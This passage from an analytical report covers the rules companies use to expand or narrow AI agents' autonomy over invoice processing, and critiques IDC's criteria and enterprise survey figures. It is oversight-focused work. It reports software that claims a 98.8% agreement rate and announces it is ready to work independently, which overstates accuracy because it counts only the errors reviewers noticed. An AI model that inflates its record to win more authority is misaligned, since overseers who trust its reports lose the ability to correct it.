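- a rationale and an indication of confidence with every output
- a proposal limited to the exact activity on which the system has been tested

IDC's approach is better than the formula in several ways. Each condition has to hold separately, so good explanations can't make up for poor accuracy. The evidence must come from the company's own data. A single serious correction blocks promotion, however good the average is. IDC also recommends running time-limited trials and, before anyone gives the system more authority, listing the situations it hasn't been tested in.

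The main weakness is how it measures accuracy. In IDC's example, software has processed 1,240 invoice exceptions in 90 days, and staff changed 15 of them, all for small amounts. The software reports an agreement rate of 98.8% and displays the message, "I am ready to handle routine invoice exceptions independently." But the 15 changes include only the errors that staff noticed, assuming all the changes were right. If staff caught half of the errors, the software made 30, an error rate of 2.4%, and if they caught 5%, it made 300, an error rate of 24%.

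IDC considers a sustained fall in the override rate the strongest available evidence that an activity is ready for automation. But the rate would also fall if reviewers gradually stopped reading, and they would still meet the condition on serious corrections because they would no longer make any. A company that adopts the scheme should therefore add either planted errors or a second check of a random sample, to show whether reviewers are still catching errors. It should also have someone other than the software's vendor write the request for more authority.

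IDC leaves each organisation to set its own accuracy and volume figures for these conditions. The conditions apply only to widening the AI's role. IDC says people must be able to take back control at any time, but it doesn't propose a rule for when they should.

### What companies report doing

In VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let AI make certain changes to live software based on automated tests alone, or were building towards this within a year. The figure was 75% in July. According to Plumb, the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

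The 56% includes 24% that were still working towards allowing such changes. The other 32% already allowed them, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Some of the fall, which the headline of Plumb's article describes as a fall in trust, could therefore be in companies' plans rather than in permissions they had already given.

The samples are also small, and different people answered each month. The August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom had no autonomous agents, and the July survey covered 108 enterprises, according to a summary by Renascence. Respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the samples weren't random. If they had been, the 19-point fall would have a margin of error of about 12 or 13 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. The share of respondents who were final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from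 44% in July to 53% in August, but the figure that fell 19 points overall also fell within this group, from 88% to 61%.

July's figure looks unusually high compared with an earlier round. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) put the share at two thirds among 157 enterprises, though it may have counted respondents without agents. The three results, roughly 67%, 75% and 56%, could mean that enterprises changed their minds over the summer or that the results vary a good deal from month to month.

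In the July round, VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* also found that companies already harmed by misleading tests were the most likely to remove people from the process. They may be ignoring the evidence of their own experience. Or they may use agents heavily, which would give them both more opportunities for failure and more to gain from automating. In that case, the failures didn't cause the decision to remove people.

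A survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG appears to show a sharper turn towards caution. Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, says that the share of technology companies identifying high-risk uses where AI is not allowed to decide alone rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter. Blake reports the survey second-hand and does not give the sample size or the wording of the question.

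KPMG's surveys of this sector can swing widely. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) for the second quarter covered 100 senior leaders at US technology companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. The share who said access to cheaper models influenced their strategy had risen by 40 percentage points since the previous quarter. A 45-point jump in the next survey may therefore partly reflect who answered or how KPMG asked. Other KPMG figures fall between the start and end points of the reported rise. KPMG gives 49% for organisations that have defined high-risk scenarios in which autonomous AI decisions are prohibited, and Cybersecurity Dive reports 43% from a KPMG survey that asked about agents.

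Even if the rise to 67% is accurate, it doesn't mean that companies are taking work back from AI. Blake says every technology company in the survey was using agents by then. A company may ban autonomous decisions on large payments so that it can allow them on small ones, which is the purpose of a severity limit.

The second-quarter survey also asked what would lead companies to override an AI output. Only 40% named a breach of a risk threshold set in advance, and 45% named a confidence or quality score below a limit. Another 23% said they override case by case without formal criteria. Accountability was clearer, since 61% assigned it to a named senior executive other than the chief executive. That executive can answer for an agent's bad payments but is unlikely to be the person who notices them as they happen, so the company still has to decide who may stop the agent.

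### When people can't take the work back

Every rule for narrowing the AI's role assumes that people are available who still know how to do the work. If the invoice company automates the 1,000 less doubtful invoices, its reviewers need 50 hours a month instead of 150. A year later, it may have moved a clerk to another department. If audits then show that it should narrow the AI's role, it has to find another 100 hours of review time a month immediately. Until it does, invoices wait or clerks approve them without reading them. Klarna, for example, began its return to human customer service with only two people.

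The clerks who remain may also have lost some of their skill, since they no longer see ordinary invoices from most suppliers. Companies already find suitable people scarce. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, 67% of the technology leaders named human oversight skills, such as judgment and knowing when to escalate, among the biggest challenges in deploying agents, though this doesn't show that automation caused the shortage.

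Lost skill can distort the decision about who should do the work. If the catch rate falls from 50% to 30% because clerks are out of practice, the review threshold for a $100 error rises from 10% to 16.7%. The rule then passes more invoices to the agent, and clerks get even less practice. Each step is correct given the company's current reviewers, but the company may end up with nobody who can check the agent or replace it.

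To prevent this, the company could have clerks decide some of the automated invoices without seeing the agent's answer. If it did this with the 425 invoices it audits each month, the work would take 42.5 hours at 6 minutes each, instead of about 21 hours for ordinary audits. The extra work would keep clerks in practice and again give the company human decisions to compare with the agent's. Someone would still have to settle any disagreements between the clerks and the agent.

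The company should also plant errors among the reviewed invoices every few months to see whether the catch rate is falling. It should occasionally switch the agent off for a day to learn whether the clerks could get through the invoices without it if it had to be shut down, for example because it had started paying a fraudster.
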